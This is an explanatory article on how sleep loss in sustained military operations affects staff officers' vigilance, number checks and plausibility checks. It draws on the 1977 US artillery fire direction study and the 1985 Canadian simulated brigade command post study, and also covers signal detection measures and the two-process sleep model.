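# Sleep loss in sustained military operations and staff officers' ability to catch errors

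## Sleep loss, staff work and three kinds of checking

Military headquarters work through the night. During a long operation, the officers who write and check the orders may go for days on very little sleep, often less than the crews they direct. They do some of their checking in the hours before dawn, when people do mental work worst. Since the 1970s, laboratories in the United States, Britain and Canada have studied how well people work with maps, messages and numbers under these conditions. The practical question behind this research is which errors an officer will miss at 0400 on the second night when approving a document drafted by someone else or by an AI agent (a program built on a language model, which staffs have begun to use for such work).

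The answer depends on how much the officer has slept, on the hour, and on the sort of mistake.

### What a staff does

A staff is the group of officers and sergeants who gather information for a commander, work out plans and turn decisions into written orders. In the US Army, the main sections are numbered 1 (personnel), 2 (intelligence), 3 (operations) and 4 (logistics). The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the field manual in force until 2022, lists duties common to every section. They include advising the commander, preparing plans and orders, and keeping a running estimate, a constantly updated judgement of whether the current operation is on track and whether the next one is feasible. An operation order gives details in lettered annexes, such as Annex D for fires (artillery and other supporting weapons) and Annex F for sustainment (supply, transport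 and similar support). A staff product is any document or data set that a headquarters produces for a commander, such as an order, a target list or an intelligence summary.

The manual makes commanders responsible for everything their staffs do or fail to do, but commanders cannot recheck it all, and current advice is that they should not try. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), an Army lessons-learned paper reprinted in Small Wars Journal, criticizes staffs for briefing raw data, such as quantities of a class of supply, when the commander needs conclusions. It uses a sum as a metaphor: if 2, 4 and 3 are the facts and 9 is the conclusion, the staff should brief the 9 and be ready to show its working if asked. This is sensible for a busy commander, but it means that a wrong 4 will usually go unnoticed because the commander never sees it. Whoever approves the product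 before it goes to the commander may be the last person to look at the individual facts.

### Sustained and continuous operations

In sustained operations, the same people work without a planned break for sleep. In continuous operations, work also goes on around the clock, but people can in principle take shifts, though their sleep is often short and broken. Belenky, Krueger and colleagues (1987) reviewed the research for the US Army in *Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance*, and expected any continuous operation to include stretches of sustained operations. Under Soviet doctrine, they noted, a unit fought for two or three days without rest, and then a fresh unit replaced it. They judged that the US Army could neither replace exhausted units this way nor rotate its soldiers in proper shifts, so its people would have to manage on little sleep, with periods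 of none.

Command centers have the same problem. In the US Air Force paper *Communication and Decisionmaking in C4ISR Sustained Operations*, Harville, Elliott and colleagues (2003) describe members who are often up for several days early in an operation and must monitor constantly even when nothing is happening.

Researchers distinguish total sleep deprivation, which means no sleep for a stated number of hours, from sleep restriction, which means shortened sleep on several nights in a row. Sleep can also be fragmented by repeated awakenings, which makes it less restorative than the same number of hours of unbroken sleep. Belenky and colleagues add that arousals too slight to notice without a recording of brain waves also do this damage, so a soldier who seems to sleep soundly beside a generator may be getting less rest than it appears. An experiment on 48 hours without sleep therefore does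 not show the effects of a week of four-hour nights, and both occur in headquarters.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The standard account of alertness combines two processes. Process S, or sleep pressure, builds with time awake and falls during sleep. Process C, driven by the body clock, rises and falls over about 24 hours whether or not the person has slept. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, traces this account to experiments on rats in Zurich in the late 1970s, which the group there soon repeated in people.

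Sleep pressure follows a simple curve. If S₀ is its level at the start and t is in hours, then

- awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2)
- asleep: S = S₀e^(−t/4.2)

Dijk (2026) reports in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* that the constants, 18.2 and 4.2 hours, come from the 1984 version of the model. Each further hour awake adds a little less sleep pressure than the one before. With these constants, an officer who normally sleeps from 2200 to 0600 has a sleep pressure of about 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. If the officer stays up, it reaches 0.73 at 0400 on the first night, 0.87 at 1700 the next afternoon, and 0.93 at 0400 on the second night.

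According to *Human brain patterns underlying vigilant attention*, a 2018 brain-imaging paper, performance partly recovers when people stay awake into the following day, most likely because the body clock's alerting signal has returned. People therefore usually perform better that afternoon than they did the night before, even though their sleep pressure is higher.

The original model had the clock's push for wakefulness peaking in the afternoon. Dijk's own later experiments put the peak at about 2200, and the strongest push towards sleep at about 0500 to 0600. An officer who feels fit to carry on at 2200 therefore has little reason to expect to feel the same at 0400. The circadian low runs from roughly 0200 to 0600. Pilots call it the "window of circadian low", the term used in *Fatigue in Aviation*, a 2021 review.

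The two processes interact, although early versions of the model assumed that their effects simply add up. A person who has been awake for only five or ten hours copes fairly well at 0600, as does someone who has been awake for 25 hours at 2200. The impairment from a long time awake and an early hour together is much larger than either alone would suggest. A headquarters that has to work at 0400 is therefore much better served by someone who got up at 2000 than by someone who has been on duty since the previous dawn.

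The model uses slow brain waves to gauge sleep pressure. These level off after a few short nights, but Dijk notes that daytime performance keeps getting worse. The curve above is therefore a better guide to one long stretch awake than to a week of restricted sleep. The model also leaves out sleep inertia, the grogginess of the first 15 to 30 minutes after waking, which can be severe in someone short of sleep. An officer woken at 0400 to sign something also has to deal with this grogginess.

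### Three ways to check one document

Suppose the document is a sustainment annex for a brigade of 4,000 soldiers. It gives the water requirement for three days, and a table at the back lists 180 deliveries.

Line 143 of the 180 has no escort listed. Any officer who looks at that line will see the gap, but it is hard to still be looking properly after 142 lines with nothing wrong. Doing so requires vigilance, which means staying ready over a long time to notice rare signals. Watching a message feed or a radar screen also requires vigilance.

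The annex puts the water requirement at 84,000 gallons. The U.S. Army's *Logistics forecasting and estimates in the brigade combat team* explains that planners forecast water per person per day. If the planning figure is four gallons, then 4,000 people need 48,000 gallons for three days, and somebody has swapped two digits. Finding this error takes a number check, which means recomputing a figure or comparing it with its source. Surplus water ties up people and equipment unnecessarily. According to the same article, units at the Army's National Training Center hauled back 59,800 gallons of bulk water in fiscal year 2015.

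Checking numbers against a source cannot catch errors in the source itself. Much of the information in such an annex comes from the logistics status reports that units send up, and the U.S. Army's *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* describes units that send them at inconsistent intervals. If a battalion's report was wrong or out of date, the annex can match it exactly and still give the wrong figures.

A plausibility check compares a claim with what one knows of the situation to see whether it can be true. According to the annex, a convoy of loaded water trucks leaves at 0500 and arrives at 0600, 120 kilometers away, after driving over mountain tracks without headlights. This entry passes a number check because the distance is right, the arrival time follows from the departure time, and the database holds the same figures. But an officer who has moved trucks at night knows that the convoy cannot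 make the trip in an hour. Much the same skill is expected under the 2014 staff manual, in which officers should "discern truth in situations where direct observation is insufficient, impossible, or impractical."

Sleep loss may affect these three kinds of checking differently. According to Belenky and colleagues, tired people have lapses, or microsleeps, of one to ten seconds in which they stop performing altogether. Between lapses they are less able to keep their attention where they want it. Their mood, motivation and initiative also decline. An officer who lapses at line 143 will not notice the missing escort, and the error will remain unless somebody reads the table again. A lapse in the middle of a multiplication is less serious, because the officer can start the sum over. The effect on catching the convoy error is harder to predict. No procedure tells anyone to question the convoy,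 so catching the error may depend on initiative, which sleep loss reduces. These predictions are inferred from the general effects of sleep loss, and only experiments can show whether they hold.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A measure of how well someone checks must count the good items they flag as well as the errors they find, because a reader who flags every line catches every error but doesn't help anyone tell which lines are wrong. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this problem, a hit is a wrong item that the reader flags, a miss is a wrong item that the reader lets through, and a false alarm is a good item that the reader flags. H is the share of wrong items flagged, and F is the share of good items flagged.

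The theory supposes that each item gives the reader some impression of wrongness. The impressions vary, for good items and bad ones alike, in two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the reader flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

- d' = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of the standard bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the reader can tell wrong items from good ones. When d' is zero, the reader is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. When c is zero, the share of wrong items the reader misses equals the share of good items the reader flags. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag items, and a negative c means the reader is ready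 to flag them.

If 5 items in a list of 100 are wrong, and a reader catches 4 of them but also flags 10 of the 95 correct ones, the hit rate H is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate F is about 0.105. Sensitivity, d', is then 0.84 + 1.25, or about 2.1, and bias, c, is about 0.2. This reader separates wrong items from correct ones fairly well and leans slightly towards passing items. If the reader catches only 3 of the wrong items, with the same 10 false alarms, d' drops to about 1.5 and c rises to about 0.5. The reader is now worse at telling wrong items from correct ones and leans further towards passing them.

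Other changes can produce the same number of hits, or fewer, for different reasons.

| Reader | Errors caught (of 5) | Good items flagged (of 95) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Catches one fewer | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Only more reluctant to flag | 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Skips half the items, reads the rest as before | 2 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The reluctant reader can still spot errors as well as before and could improve by flagging more often. Flagging more often would not return the reader who catches 3 errors with 10 false alarms to the original performance, because it would add false alarms as well as hits.

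Because errors are rare, the best threshold depends heavily on how serious a miss is. If a miss and a false alarm counted the same, a reader with a d' of 2.1 would make the fewest wrong calls with c at about 1.4. That reader would raise fewer than one false alarm per list, on average, but would catch fewer than two of the five errors, which is too few for a target list. With only five errors, a single catch also moves H by twenty percentage points, so one document gives only a rough estimate of a reader's H. Experimenters need many planted errors or many readers.

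### Pace, output and machine drafts

Throughput is the amount of correct work done per unit of time, so it combines speed and accuracy. An officer who correctly checks 60 lines an hour when rested and 30 when tired has lost half their throughput without making more mistakes. This can happen in a self-paced task, where the worker sets the speed and tiredness can show as slowness rather than error. Checking an annex is self-paced unless a deadline, such as an order due out at 0430, sets the speed. Belenky and colleagues warn that accuracy suffers sooner in work paced by a deadline. The most common laboratory measure of sleepiness, the psychomotor vigilance test, is a reaction-time test, usually ten minutes long, that counts slow and missed responses. It does not measure an officer's ability to judge whether a convoy can cross a mountain in an hour.

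An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a multi-step task, such as drafting an annex from databases, without a human directing each step. Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong recommendation without checking it well enough to find the error. A rested officer can do this as easily as a tired one. The reader in the table who skips half the items might have dozed through them or trusted the software, and d' and c would be the same in both cases. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to record which lines the reader opened and compared with their sources.

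## Artillery fire direction teams kept awake for up to 48 hours (1977)

In 1977, scientists recorded, step by step, how artillery teams handled messages, maps and numbers while they went without sleep. The scientists came from three US military laboratories: the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, the Naval Health Research Center and the Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine at Natick, Massachusetts. They taped every voice, filmed the room and kept the log books and plotting sheets, so they could tell which steps a tired team did slowly, got wrong or left out.

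### Gunnery by hand

A fire direction center turns requests for artillery fire into settings for the guns. The targets are usually kilometers away and out of the gunners' sight, so the gunners depend on these settings to aim. The teams in this study used charts, slide rules and nomograms (printed scales for reading off the answer to a calculation) because they had no digital computers.

Each team had five men. The radio operator received messages, decoded them and kept a log. Two chart operators separately plotted each target and measured its distance and direction from the guns. One of them also calculated a correction for the difference in height between the guns and the target. A sergeant, whose job title was "computer," applied the remaining corrections and passed the settings to the guns. An officer supervised the team, double-checked its work and was responsible for it.

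In *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat* (1981), Banderet, Stokes and colleagues explain that they chose these teams partly because other command and communications posts do many of the same tasks. A staff section preparing a sustainment annex also takes figures from messages, copies them, calculates with them and compares the results. Fire direction centers had worked by hand since the First World War and had developed routines to keep mistakes from reaching the guns. Team members read information back to whoever had sent it, and when the two charts disagreed by more than a set amount, the team had to find out why.

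Unlike most staff work, fire missions also have correct answers. The gunnery department of the Army's artillery school calculated the correct settings by hand, and the experimenters compared them with the settings each team had sent.

### Six-hour blocks of work

The volunteers were men aged 18 to 24 from two battalions of the 82nd Airborne Division. They worked in a tent inside a chamber kept at a comfortable temperature, with better light than they would have had in the field. Role players acted out a scripted battle over three simulated radio networks, answered the telephone as the gun crews and ran the gun sound effects.

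The script ran in six-hour blocks, each with about the same amount and mix of work, so if a team did worse in its seventh block than in its first, harder work was unlikely to be the reason. Each block included a simulated move of about 48 minutes, when the men sat in a mock vehicle with recorded helicopter noise, ate, filled in questionnaires and gave urine samples. Afterwards they had to get their bearings on new terrain.

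All four teams had the same five-hour orientation and three eight-hour days of practice. Every trial began at 0700, two hours after the men got up. The experimenters told Teams 1 and 4 that their single trial could last 86 hours, but did not think people could keep up such work that long without sleep. Teams 2 and 3 each had two 38-hour trials with 34 hours of rest in between, and knew roughly how long each trial would last. No team was allowed to work in shifts or leave to sleep.

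Team 1 stopped at 0700 after 48 hours, when one of its chart operators decided to quit and the officer withdrew the whole team. Team 4 stopped at 0400 after 45 hours. Team 2 finished both trials, although some men napped at their places in the last 18 hours of the second. Team 3 lost a chart operator six hours into its second trial, but the other four men took this as a challenge and finished, with the officer working the chart.

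### Urgent missions and prepared ones

The teams handled two main kinds of fire mission. In an unplanned mission, someone called for fire on a new target and the team had to calculate the gun settings at once. Several small adjustments often followed. Preplanned targets arrived in coded messages before any call for fire. The team was supposed to calculate the settings for these targets as soon as it could and send them to the guns, which could then fire within seconds if called on. The call to fire came for 50 to 70% of preplanned targets, usually at least 15 minutes after the message.

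All four teams kept their settings for unplanned missions generally accurate to the end, but Teams 1, 2 and 4 slowed down. An adjustment took about 30 seconds at the start, and their median time rose by more than 35%. In the video recordings, the men took longer over their own steps and relied more on the team's double checks.

Work on the preplanned targets suffered more. Banderet and colleagues measured it by treating the center as a service counter with a queue. Efficiency scores ranged from 0% for a team that never dealt with any target to 100% for one that dealt with every target instantly. The score fell when targets piled up or took longer to process. Team 1 dropped from a best of 77% to 33%, mostly in its last six hours. Team 4 fell from 77% to 42% over 42 hours, and then to 18% in the three hours before it stopped. Team 3 stayed between 68% and 75% throughout its first trial.

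The consequences appeared when somebody called for fire on one of these targets. For single calls, the median response time started at about 8 to 10 seconds, according to *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, a 1980 companion report by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues. After 42 hours, Team 1 was taking more than five times as long as at the start.

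The longest delays came when several missions arrived together. At about 45 hours, between 0215 and 0400, Team 1's median response time to preplanned targets in these periods exceeded 300 seconds, although artillery doctrine called for fire in under 20. This was 10 to 12 times as long as in similar periods at the start, which implies a starting time of roughly 25 to 30 seconds.

The team had failed to prepare the settings in advance, so it had to calculate them from scratch while other missions waited. The arithmetic itself had not become ten times slower. Anyone watching only the single unplanned missions would have seen a team that was still accurate but somewhat slower, and would have had little warning of this failure.

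### Errors on purpose and by accident

The experimenters measured errors in mils, a unit of angle equal to 1/6,400 of a full circle. At a range of five kilometers, an error of ten mils in direction puts a shell about 50 meters to one side. The experimenters counted settings within three mils of the right answer as accurate.

In Teams 1 and 4, errors of 7 to 14 mils became steadily more common, mostly on preplanned targets. They usually came from omitted corrections, many of which the men had skipped deliberately to save time. Role players complained if a team took longer than a limit of 20 to 60 seconds to respond to a call on a preplanned target, but they usually complained about accuracy only when the error was over 30 mils. This feedback encouraged teams to skip corrections, because they could avoid a complaint about speed without provoking one about accuracy. Staff officers can face a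 similar choice, since a late order draws a complaint within minutes but an unchecked figure may never draw one.

A missing correction is also hard for the next person to find. Recomputing the setting from the same inputs gives the same wrong answer, so the checker has to know which corrections belong in the calculation and confirm that each was included.

Team 1 also made more large errors, of 30 to 1,798 mils, between 24 and 48 hours. The other teams showed no such increase. Across the teams, large errors could arise at almost any step:

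- Someone copied or decoded the target's coordinates wrongly, or plotted them in the wrong place.
- Someone misread a distance, a direction or the scale of a nomogram.
- Someone reversed two digits when reading the settings to the guns.
- The team told the guns to use the wrong propellant charge for the settings it had sent.
- The team sent the settings for a different preplanned target from the one it meant.

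A number check should catch most of these slips, because the correct figure was on a chart, in a message or in the log. But when a team sent settings for the wrong target, each number could be correct for the target it belonged to, so only a comparison with the original request would have revealed the mistake.

Banderet and colleagues expected the sergeant and the officer to notice very large errors, and suggest that the ones that got through may reflect lapses in memory, perception or thinking. They also caution that the size of an error depends partly on luck, because the same mental slip can change a number by very different amounts. For example, reversing the last two digits of 2,367 changes it by 9, while reversing the first two changes it by 900.

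The clearest figures on individual accuracy come from Team 4, where the probability that one chart operator would produce an inaccurate plot rose from 0.08 to 0.36 over the trial. The other operator got through fewer targets but plotted them more precisely. Each time their charts disagreed by too much, both operators and the officer had to resolve the difference while the sergeant waited. Comparing charts kept some bad plots from reaching the guns, but it took more and more of the team's time as the first operator's plotting got worse.

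Neither report gives the proportion of mistakes that the double checks caught. The published errors are those that got through to the guns, so readers cannot calculate a hit rate or d' for the men doing the checking.

### The tasks that teams dropped

Between fire missions, the teams had four kinds of preparation to do. Preplanning meant working out settings for a new target from a coded message. Prioritizing meant telling the guns which two of 16 preplanned targets currently mattered most. Revising meant working out settings for 12 targets on a written list after each move. Updating meant applying new weather corrections to 12 targets about two and a half hours into each block.

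The table shows how much of each task the teams never completed in the first 36 hours of their first trial.

| Task | Who did it | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preplanning | Whole team | 4% | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| Prioritizing | Radio operator and sergeant | 8% | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Revising | Everyone but the radio operator | 4% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Updating | Sergeant | 100% | 12% | 36% | 86% |

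Every team neglected updating more than any other task. Banderet and colleagues point out that one man did it alone, and nobody asked him for the result or told him whether he had done it well. The other three tasks brought no direct feedback either, but each began with a message or a list and involved at least two people. A team that had skipped preplanning for a target also discovered the omission when a call came to fire on it.

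Updating mattered less than most of the work, because skipping it caused errors of only 3 to 10 mils. But this cannot fully explain why the teams left so much of it undone, because skipping the revising caused equally small errors and they left much less of that undone.

Sleep loss explains only part of the neglect. Team 1 did hardly any updating from the beginning, and Team 4 stopped after a token effort early on, before either team had missed a night's sleep. Both seem to have decided, at once or gradually, that they had no time for it. Teams 2 and 3 provide better evidence that tiredness made things worse. Team 3's updating deteriorated after 18 hours in both trials, and Team 2's updating suffered more than its other preparation between 24 and 30 hours of the second trial.

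The work of Team 4's radio operator shows the same pattern. He was supposed to decode reports of friendly units' locations, a task he did alone and could skip with little consequence in the simulation. The share he left undecoded rose from about 30% to about 80%. Over the same hours, he still decoded nearly all the messages about preplanned targets, which the chart operators needed before they could start.

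When a role player named a new priority target, the sergeant often only had to announce its number, because the settings were already at the guns. Three of the four sergeants increasingly failed to do this important task. In Team 3, the settings were already at the guns in 96% of the cases the sergeant missed, and even in Team 4 the figure was 67%. Banderet and colleagues suspect that the sergeants were so busy catching up on preplanning that they either did not hear the message or forgot it.

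Manning, a Walter Reed psychologist, saw something similar outside the laboratory during months spent with US artillery units in West Germany in 1978, described in *Human Factors in Sustaining High Rates of Artillery Fire* (1985). As gun crews tired during exercises, they still fired promptly and accurately, but they put up camouflage nets slowly or not at all and left machine guns unmanned. Wire crews might quickly connect the fire direction center to the guns but leave out the lines to the perimeter. The neglected jobs were self-paced, and Manning warns that headquarters are vulnerable too, because good planning is also self-paced. These were informal observations without a count or a comparison group, but they involved complete units doing their usual jobs.

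Reviewing a document has much in common with updating. One officer usually does it alone. The commander asks for the finished order, but nobody asks whether the officer compared line 143 with its source or points it out if the officer did not. On a bad night, the officer will probably approve the document on time but skip some of the checks. This inference from gunnery to staff work is uncertain because a staff officer may take a possible error in a target list much more seriously than the sergeants took a weather correction. The missed priority targets suggest that importance alone does not protect a task from sleep loss, but they do not show how much it would protect document review.

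### Did tired teams fire on a hospital?

Belenky, Penetar and colleagues tell a well-known story about this study in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, a Walter Reed chapter written after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, when the investigators called for fire on a hospital, for example, early in the simulation, the team would check its situation map, see what the target was and question the request. After about 24 hours the teams stopped keeping their maps up to date, and from then on "they would fire without hesitation, regardless of the nature of the target."

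If this happened as described, it is directly relevant to plausibility checks, because the men would have been calculating correctly while failing to notice that they should not fire at all. The chapter's only source for the study is a 1981 report by Banderet and colleagues, which does not contain this result. The report lists the kinds of request in the script, and none is a call for fire on a hospital or another protected place. The script also included occasional nonstandard missions to add variety and evoke special responses. A call for fire on a hospital could have been one of these, but Banderet and colleagues do not mention it.

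In the closest passage, the officer of Team 4 "showed concern for clearance of targets in restricted areas" until he agreed with his sergeant that the men had had enough. If anything, this describes an officer still worried about targets in restricted areas late in the trial. Banderet and colleagues report that Teams 1 and 4 made several errors that would have endangered friendly troops, but a plotting mistake can send a shell near friendly troops even when no one has misjudged the target.

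The story could still be true. Walter Reed scientists helped design and run the study, and the 1981 report presents only data collected by the Natick and Navy investigators. The Walter Reed scientists may have made their own observations, and Belenky was already working there in 1978.

Two earlier Walter Reed accounts contain part of this story, but neither mentions a hospital. Manning's 1985 report, which expands a 1979 article, lists self-paced tasks that the teams increasingly neglected, including keeping the tactical situation posted and plotting "no fire zones," the areas that the guns must not hit. In their 1987 review for the Army, Belenky and colleagues added that by the end "targets became simply grid coordinates" and that the teams had lost their sense of the nature and value of what they were firing at.

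The hospital therefore appears only in the latest of these accounts, at least ten years after the experiment. None of them gives the number of such requests, when they came, which teams received them or how often a rested team objected. The neglect of the map has better support, since Manning describes it and the rising number of undecoded position reports in Team 4 fits it. The claim that tired teams fired on a hospital without question is an anecdote from people well placed to hear it rather than a measured result.

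Even if the story is accurate, it does not show that the men could no longer recognize a bad target. In the chapter's version, they fired because their map was out of date. After each simulated move a team had to set up for new terrain, and if nobody had plotted the no-fire zones there, a man looking at the chart would have seen nothing wrong with the coordinates. A rested man with the same chart might have fired too. To find out whether sleep loss weakens judgement itself, an experimenter would have to give tired and rested people the same up-to-date information.

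The chapter also draws a sharper contrast between intact calculation and lost judgement than the published data support. Belenky and colleagues write that over 36 hours the teams' ability to work out accurate settings was "unimpaired." That is roughly right for unplanned missions, if one ignores the slowing, but wrong for preplanned targets, on which Teams 1 and 4 became steadily less accurate. It also leaves out the large errors that Team 1 made after 24 hours.

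### Four teams and one night

With only four teams, differences between them are hard to interpret. Teams 1 and 4, the two teams that expected 86 hours of work, deteriorated most. They had also shown less mastery of the task at the start, and Team 4 was the least experienced. Banderet and colleagues think the prospect of such a long trial harmed their performance early on, but accept that training and experience could also explain the difference.

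The weaker teams seem to have had little spare capacity, judging by their conversations during quiet spells. Each block contained two lulls of 10 to 12 minutes without new missions. Team 2 rested and chatted during these lulls, typically making fewer than three standard task communications for every ten other remarks. After the first 12 hours, Team 1 made more standard task communications than other remarks in its lulls, until the last hours before it stopped. Banderet and colleagues found that this shift towards task talk came before the backlog of unfinished targets grew. Later, task talk declined even though the backlog was still growing, and the men began to depart from standard procedure and talk about other subjects. A team that works through every break may therefore be close to falling behind, even if its output still looks normal.

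The study had no control group that worked the same blocks but slept at night, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from long hours of repetitive work in a small chamber rather than from lost sleep. The detailed figures for individuals also come only from Team 4, which the researchers analyzed first because its output had changed most. They published the measures that got worse with time and noted that many others did not. The rise from 0.08 to 0.36 in bad plots comes from one man in the weakest team and doesn't show how a typical plotter would perform. The setting was also less like staff work than that of a later Canadian experiment, in which people handled a brigade's message traffic for 54 hours.

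Banderet and colleagues expected well-trained teams working by hand to function effectively under a heavy load for 38 hours without sleep, provided that the men were not already short of sleep and conditions were otherwise good. The teams might have to rely more on double checks and work more slowly. The researchers did not regard 48 hours as a true limit, since Teams 1 and 4 could have continued in combat for an uncertain time, perhaps getting steadily worse.

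The condition about prior sleep can be hard to meet even when a team has time to rest. Team 2 had 34 hours off in a dormitory before its second trial. The men slept for 11 to 14 hours after the first trial, but on the night before the second, their officer slept for only one hour and one of the chart operators for three and a half. The team still finished the second trial, but its efficiency was slightly lower and its members were voicing doubts by the 27th hour.

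The figure of 38 hours also depends on the starting time. A trial that begins at 0700 and lasts 38 hours ends at 2100 the next evening, when the circadian drive for wakefulness is strong, and includes only one circadian low. Only Teams 1 and 4 worked into a second night. Team 4 gave up at 0400, and Team 1 had its slowest responses between 0215 and 0400 and withdrew at 0700. Manning calculated how long a unit that cannot choose when the fighting starts would have before its second circadian low. It would have most of two days if the enemy attacked at dawn, 29 hours if the attack came at 2100, and 26 hours if it came at midnight.

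## A simulated brigade command post over 54 hours (Canada, 1985)

Unlike the artillery teams, who had a second chart and a supervising officer to catch their mistakes, a duty officer in a headquarters may read the night's messages alone. *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance* (Angus and Heslegrave, 1985) describes an experiment at a Canadian defence laboratory in which people did this job for 54 hours without sleep. Their work included tests of coding, arithmetic, logic and listening.

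### Messages, maps and tests

The twelve participants were women aged 19 to 24, all students at the University of Toronto. Each played an operations duty officer, following a scripted conflict through messages on her screen. The women spent a day learning the military terms, procedures and tests, and slept in the laboratory from 2300 to 0700. They started work at 0900 on Thursday and finished at 1500 on Saturday. Each worked alone in a room without a clock, and experimenters watching on closed-circuit television woke anyone who fell asleep.

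The 54 hours consisted of nine identical six-hour blocks, with rests of 5 to 20 minutes between work sessions. Each participant spent about half the time on messages. The screen showed how many urgent and routine messages were waiting, and the urgent ones always came first. After reading a message, she answered questions about it, such as where a unit was, how much equipment it had or when it would arrive. She also moved pins on a wall map and filed handwritten summaries. The computer would not show an old message again, so some later answers depended on what she had written down.

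Participants took the tests between messages and in separate sessions. In one subtraction test, the screen showed a problem such as 674 − 8. The participant kept subtracting 8 for a minute, typing 666, 658, 650 and so on. Each answer disappeared once she had typed it, so she had to remember it. A harder version showed only the 674, and she had to subtract 9, then 8, 7, 6 and 5 before returning to 9.

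Each logic item paired a sentence, such as "A is preceded by B", with the letters AB or BA. The participant had to decide whether the sentence was true of the letters, as this example is for BA but not for AB. The task is a very simple form of checking a statement against its source.

For the coding test, the women turned six-digit map references into four-letter codes, and codes back into references, using a key shown on the screen. In the reaction test, they pressed a different key for each of four brigade headquarters as its name appeared. In the vigilance test, they listened to tones through headphones for half an hour and had to press a key whenever they heard a short one. Most tones lasted a quarter of a second, and about one in nine was a twentieth of a second shorter.

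### Two drops, with little recovery between them

The table gives scores as a share of the starting level. The vigilance score is the percentage of short tones detected, and the other scores are the number of correct answers per minute.

| Test | First night | Second night |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 76% | 43% |
| Logical reasoning | 57% | 26% |
| Encoding and decoding | 72% | 41% |
| Auditory vigilance | 66% | 38% |

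Scores on the reaction, logic and coding tests dropped at about 0500 on the first night, stayed fairly level through the following day and evening, and dropped again at about 0500 on the second night. The women showed very little of the usual daytime recovery. Angus and Heslegrave suggest that the constant mental work had used up the spare capacity that normally allows this recovery.

Message handling, the most realistic part of the experiment, followed a similar course. The women got faster until about 2100 on the first day, while they were still learning the job. They slowed overnight, held steady until about midnight on the second night and then slowed sharply. Angus and Heslegrave report how long the messages took but not how accurately the women handled them, partly because one mistake could cause others later in the script.

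### Slower answers and missed signals

The reaction, logic and coding tests were self-paced, and scores fell because the women gave fewer correct answers per minute. The number of wrong answers per minute hardly changed, apart from a rise on the reaction test at 0500 on the second night.

A person who makes the same number of mistakes per minute but gives fewer right answers is less accurate as well as slower. Suppose a rested person gives ten right answers and one wrong answer a minute on the logic test, so that 9% of her answers are wrong. If her right answers fall to 26% of that level and she still makes one mistake a minute, 28% of her answers are wrong.

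In the vigilance test, the next tone came whether or not the listener was ready. By the second night, the women were missing more than half of the short tones they would have caught when rested. (These figures come from nine of the twelve, because equipment failures lost some of the data for the other three.)

Naitoh (1969) attributes this kind of difference to lapses in *Sleep Loss and Its Effects on Performance*, a review for the US Navy. Lapses slow people down in a self-paced task, but can make them miss an answer when they don't control the pace. In one test he describes, volunteers kept adding 7 in their heads and pressed keys to record each total. Before losing any sleep, one man attempted six additions in half a minute. After two nights without sleep, he managed three in the same time, going correctly from 407 to 414 and 421 with long gaps between key presses.

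The same contrast appeared in a British Army trial, Early Call I, in which paratroopers defended positions on a moor for up to nine days. Haslam describes two shooting tests in *The Military Performance of Soldiers in Continuous Operations*. In one, the men fired five rounds at a fixed mark in their own time and tried to place the shots close together. The average size of their best groups stayed between 2 and 2.75 inches throughout. In the other, targets popped up for five seconds at unpredictable intervals of up to seven minutes. By the ninth day, men allowed three hours of sleep a night were hitting 37% of these targets, and men allowed an hour and a half were hitting 28%.

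The men could still shoot, but they told the researchers afterwards that their eyes had wandered from the places where targets might appear. Haslam adds that the men had also thoroughly practiced placing shots close together, so shooting at their own pace may not be the only reason they could still do it.

### How a deadline changes a number check

A deadline harms a tired person's work only if it demands more speed than they can manage. Naitoh describes an experiment by the American sleep researchers Williams and Lubin in which people added pairs of digits played from a recording. Two nights without sleep made no measurable difference when a pair came every two seconds, but sleep-deprived people completed fewer sums when a pair came every 1.25 seconds.

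Adding a mental step had much the same effect as increasing the speed. When people had to add a further fixed number to each total in their heads, one night without sleep reduced their scores even at the slower rate. Recomputing a brigade's water requirement involves a similar step. An officer who multiplies 4,000 soldiers by four gallons has to hold 16,000 in mind while multiplying by three days. Writing down the 16,000 should make the check easier to resume after a lapse.

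The Canadian figures allow a rough estimate for the annex with 180 deliveries. Suppose a rested officer checks 60 lines an hour against their sources, judging 57 correctly and 3 wrongly, counting both misses and false alarms as wrong. If the officer slows down on the second night as much as the women did on the coding test, correct judgements fall to about 23 an hour. The estimate assumes that wrong judgements stay at 3 an hour.

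| Reviewer | Time taken | Lines judged | Wrong judgements | Lines unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 3 hours | 180 | 9 | 0 |
| Second night, no deadline | 6.8 hours | 180 | about 20 | 0 |
| Second night, due in 3 hours | 3 hours | 79 | 9 | 101 |

Without a deadline, the tired officer reads everything but takes more than twice as long and makes more than twice as many wrong judgements. With three hours to finish, the officer leaves more than half of the lines unread. If five errors are spread evenly through the list, about three are in the unread part. The officer could hurry through all 180 lines, but the check would then resemble the faster addition test, and the Canadian data do not show how many errors the officer would miss.

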